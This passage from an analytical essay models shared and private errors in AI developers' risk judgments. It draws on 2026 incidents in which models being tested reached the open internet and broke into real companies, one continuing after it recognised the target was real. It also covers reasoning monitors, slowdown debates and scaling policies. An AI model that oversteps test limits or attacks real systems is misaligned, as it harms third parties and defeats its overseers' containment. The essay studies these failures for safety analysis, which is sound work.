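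It is also unclear what each party believed about internet access. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta as blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic describes a "misunderstanding" and says neither side knew about the open access. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically use the internet. If so, Irregular may have considered some access normal while the developers thought there was none. This makes little difference to the split between shared and private error, because the developers were all wrong in the same direction. It does matter for prevention, because a better technical check would not resolve a disagreement about what the test was supposed to be.

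The total number of incidents is uncertain too. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular did not say how many there were. Google's confirmation came about seven weeks after Irregular says it notified the developers concerned, so anyone who counted in August would have found three companies instead of four.

The failures at OpenAI and Irregular both seem to reflect an underestimate of how far a capable model would go when it got stuck on a task. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it used them on many training runs but not on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It estimates that its present system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models broke in. Anthropic acknowledges that a test range containing only fictional targets can appear low-risk, and that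 monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The two cases had no common contractor, so this misjudgment is better evidence of a bias shared across the industry than the open internet access is.

The error was optimistic, but disclosed incidents would lean that way even if companies were too cautious as often as they were too confident. A company has an incident to report when its containment turns out weaker than it thought, but has nothing to report when containment turns out stronger.

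The size of the error is also hard to judge, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a probability to compare with the outcome. Both had assumed that their models could not get online at all in these tests. Anthropic's six runs amount to one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If a company had predicted that one run in 10,000 would reach a real system, its record would look better than expected.

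The developers' models also made a kind of risk judgment. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so they all started from the same false premise. The oldest model recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. The second suspected as much but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google reports that its model also stopped at that point. The false instruction was a shared error and the models' different reactions were private errors, although Anthropic warns that the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

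The way the error came to light fits the theory's predictions about discussion. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look, and Anthropic found its own cases within three days. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. The first of these incidents dated from April, so at least two competitors learned within about a week of a mistake that had gone unnoticed for three months. It helped that one company had learned a specific fact that the others could check. An exchange of risk estimates would not have conveyed that fact.

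### Calls to slow down and decisions to hold back

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that AI companies and governments coordinate to slow development while they put more safety measures in place. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among those who expressed support for a slower pace, according to WOWO's *Zuckerberg says AI companies should set their own pace on safety*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that each company has both the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety requires it (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He said that users will not want agents that ignore their instructions and that a company is liable if its system causes harm. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse system for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait.

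In the remarks that Mathur quotes, Zuckerberg claims that companies can manage the danger separately, not that it is small. These statements therefore don't show that his risk estimate is lower than Amodei's, a gap that would count as private noise. Two people could both put the risk of a release at 3 percent and still disagree about whether an industry-wide agreement is the right response.

His argument is strongest for harms that fall on a company's own customers, such as an agent that leaks their data. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. It also doesn't solve the unilateralist's curse, because Meta's delay holds back only Meta's system.

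The companies' decisions differed less than their leaders' statements. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it says has significantly set back its research. Later in September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) described how OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI and Meta had thus each held back a system on their own, although their leaders disagreed about a common slowdown.

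Private noise can't be measured from these decisions either, because they concerned different systems. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been more dangerous than Muse. OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks earlier, which shows how much one company's decisions can vary when the system changes. To isolate private noise, two companies would have to assess the same system, which competitors rarely do.

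Meta's launch of its Muse AI agent also shows how much internal pressure and concern can precede one company's decision. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes a security flaw that could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases. UNN's summary of the same investigation, *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, reports that security teams worked nights and weekends to fix the problems before the launch. An unnamed source at Meta said that the teams had to fix them without delaying the launch, and that many leading engineers considered a major data breach inevitable.

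This does not contradict Zuckerberg's account, because a company can delay a product for months and still hurry at the end. Last-minute security work is also common before a big launch. But if the source is right, either the engineers thought the risk was much higher than the estimate the company acted on, or the company's leaders accepted a risk that the engineers would not have, and the launch alone is not enough to tell which.

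Executives' public statements may not express their beliefs at all. Quartz reads an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 partly as a way of positioning his company. A common slowdown would hurt a company in the lead less than one trying to catch up, so an executive's opinion about it may depend on where the company stands. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places Zuckerberg closer to Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Huang heads Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies and earns more when they build more, so he would say this whether or not he believed it.

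### Danger classifications and stated probabilities

Developers also grade how dangerous their models could be, and these grades are closer to risk estimates than speeches are. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber danger as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). In August it wrote that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it assigned that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic assessed chemical and biological risk in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. It judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons of either kind.

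OpenAI's "Critical" refers to hacking and Anthropic's threshold to weapons, and the two companies were grading different models, so the grades don't show that OpenAI is more worried. The grades also describe what a model could do before safeguards, whereas the risk of a release depends on the safeguards too. A company that assigns a high grade and then restricts access may estimate a lower final risk than one that assigns a low grade and restricts nothing.

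Two companies could grade the same model differently for the same hazard because they use different rules for assigning grades. Suppose both think there is a 20 percent chance that the model has some dangerous ability. One assigns the higher grade once the chance exceeds 10 percent, because it can't rule the ability out, while the other waits until the ability is more likely than not. The first company will grade the model as dangerous and the second will not. An observer who treated the grades as estimates would mistake the whole gap between their thresholds, 2.2 in log-odds, for disagreement about the risk.

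Probabilities of catastrophe avoid the problem of thresholds, but leaders seldom give them in a comparable form. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent dates from 2025 at the latest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage, a phrase that can't be converted into log-odds. His September proposal to slow development could mean that his estimate had risen, or only that his view of the remedies had changed.

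The range of 10 to 25 percent also reflects one man's uncertainty. Measuring disagreement among leaders would require several of them to answer the same question at the same time. The Anthropic employee's September 2026 estimate of more than 10 percent was for the death of all humans within ten years, which is a narrower event than things going catastrophically wrong for civilisation.

Believing that catastrophe is likely need not make a leader more cautious about a release. One leader might put the overall risk at 15 percent if his company releases its system and 15.5 percent if it doesn't, because he thinks a less careful rival would then set the pace. By his own estimate, the release makes the world slightly safer. Another might put the overall risk at 2 percent with her company's release and 1 percent without it. She is far less worried in general but has a much better reason to hold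 back. A developer's public estimate of the risk from AI as a whole is therefore weak evidence of how risky they consider a particular release.

### When the limit depends on rivals

An observer who sees only a company's decision can't tell a low risk estimate from a high limit *L*. Suppose competition leads every developer to accept an extra amount of risk, *c*. The safety margin shrinks from *m* to *m* − *c*, and the condition for a wrong go-ahead becomes

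$$B + e_i < -(m-c), \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad (B-c) + e_i < -m.$$

In the second form, commercial pressure has the same effect as an additional optimistic bias of size *c*. Five companies that estimate the risk correctly but raise their limit by 0.5 will release the same systems as five that keep the old limit but underestimate the risk by 0.5. If the pressure differs between companies, the differences look like private noise.

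Anthropic's written policy makes its decision to pause development depend on its competitors. In February 2026, the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

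To see what this does to the evidence, take a company that accepts a risk of 1 percent when it is well ahead and 5 percent when a rival is close. It estimates the risk of its next step at 3 percent. With a comfortable lead it stops, and when the rival catches up it goes on, although its estimate has not changed. Someone who knew only about the 1 percent limit would conclude that the company's estimate had fallen below 1 percent, and would be wrong by at least 1.1 in log-odds. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's policy does not state its limit in this form.)

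The rule can also make companies act alike without any shared misjudgment. If three companies with such a policy are close together, none has a significant lead, so none pauses. All three may correctly judge the risk too high, but to an outsider they would seem to agree that it is acceptable. If they voted on whether the system is dangerous, all three would say yes, but the vote would change nothing unless they had also agreed to follow the result.

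The policy doesn't prove that Anthropic will always continue when rivals are close. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July 2026, the day it found signs that a model might have reached the internet. But the revised policy concerns development, and a pause in testing is shorter and less disruptive than a pause in development.

### Competition as a rival explanation

Some people would argue that estimation errors have little to do with releases. On this view, the companies know roughly how dangerous their systems are but release them because a company that stops alone loses money and influence without reducing the danger. The revised policy fits this explanation, as does the belief attributed earlier to Musk and to Anthropic's staff that the race would go on without them. Amodei calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz. If the argument is right, averaging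 the companies' estimates would be pointless, because those estimates are already roughly correct.

How far this undermines the error model depends on how much competition has raised developers' own risk limit. In the next table, the true risk is 1 above the public's limit, and each developer's total error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, with half of its variance shared (ρ = 0.5). The first column shows how far competition raises the developers' limit above the public's, and the other columns show the chance of a release that the public's limit would rule out.

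| Rise in the developers' limit | One named developer decides | Any one of five can act | The average of five decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A moderate rise in the risk developers will accept makes the curse more dangerous, because a smaller optimistic error is then enough for a release. Averaging prevents more releases at a rise of 0.5 than it does without competition. At a rise of 2, the true risk is below the developers' own limit, so a developer with no error would release the system every time. Averaging then does worse than relying on one named developer, because the average is more accurate. The objection is correct in this case, and only changing the limit would help, for example through a law or a binding agreement.

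The companies' conduct in 2026 suggests that their risk estimates still affected some of their decisions. OpenAI stopped tests and training after it learned what its models had done, and accepted a delay. A company that would go ahead whatever its estimate would have had no reason to react to new evidence about the danger. But the evidence became public at the same time, so OpenAI may have been responding to reputational damage or the prospect of lawsuits. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a slightly clearer example because it followed internal tests, although the earlier incidents had already put the company under scrutiny.

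Competition also can't explain the containment failures by itself. None of the four companies gained anything when its model broke into a stranger's systems, and each could have prevented it for far less than it costs to develop a model. They were mistaken about a fact, and competition may explain why. Irregular writes that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which typically involves thousands of simulations. It normally checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but its initial review missed this little-known domain. A contractor with more time might repeat such checks before every run, as Irregular now recommends. Commercial pressure can therefore increase errors as well as the limit, and since a hurried contractor works for several developers, they will share some of the additional error.

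Companies can also share an error in estimating whether the race would go on regardless of what they do. Each of five developers might be willing to stop if the others did, but think that the others would not. They would then all continue because of a shared mistake about one another, even if their estimates of the technical risk were perfect. Amodei, Altman and Musk all spoke in favour of a slower pace within a few days, which is weak evidence that this mistake exists, because such statements are easy to make and Zuckerberg's refusal gives the others a reason not to act on them. Unlike a shared error about the technology, this one would shrink if the companies could make commitments that others can verify.

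### A direction for the shared error, but no value for ρ

The incidents indicate that in mid-2026 several leading developers were too optimistic about how well they could contain their models during tests, and that they shared at least part of that optimism. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress erred in the same direction, but their forecasts didn't cover safeguards. The conclusion may not apply to releases, because the companies tested without some of the protections they use in their products, and Anthropic believes its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

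Private noise averages zero across developers by definition, so it has no overall direction. Evidence could at most show the direction of each company's error. The statements, grades and decisions of 2026 do not establish this, because each apparent difference between OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could come from different systems, definitions or limits.

Estimating ρ requires the variances of both errors, and one clear case of a shared error is not enough to estimate a variance. In one possible industry, the shared bias has a variance of 1 and private noise has a variance of 0.1, so ρ is 0.91. The companies' limits have a variance of 0.9. In another possible industry, the shared bias has a variance of 0.1 and private noise has a variance of 1, so ρ is 0.09. All the companies there have the same limit.

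For any given system, the companies' decisions vary by the same amount in both industries, because private noise and differences in limits add up to 1 in each. Suppose an incident reveals a shared bias of −0.5 on one decision. If the bias is normally distributed around zero, its probability density at −0.5 is 0.35 in the first industry and 0.36 in the second. An observer who thought the two industries equally likely before the incident should still think them about equally likely afterwards, even though averaging five developers' estimates would remove most of the error variance in one and very little in the other.
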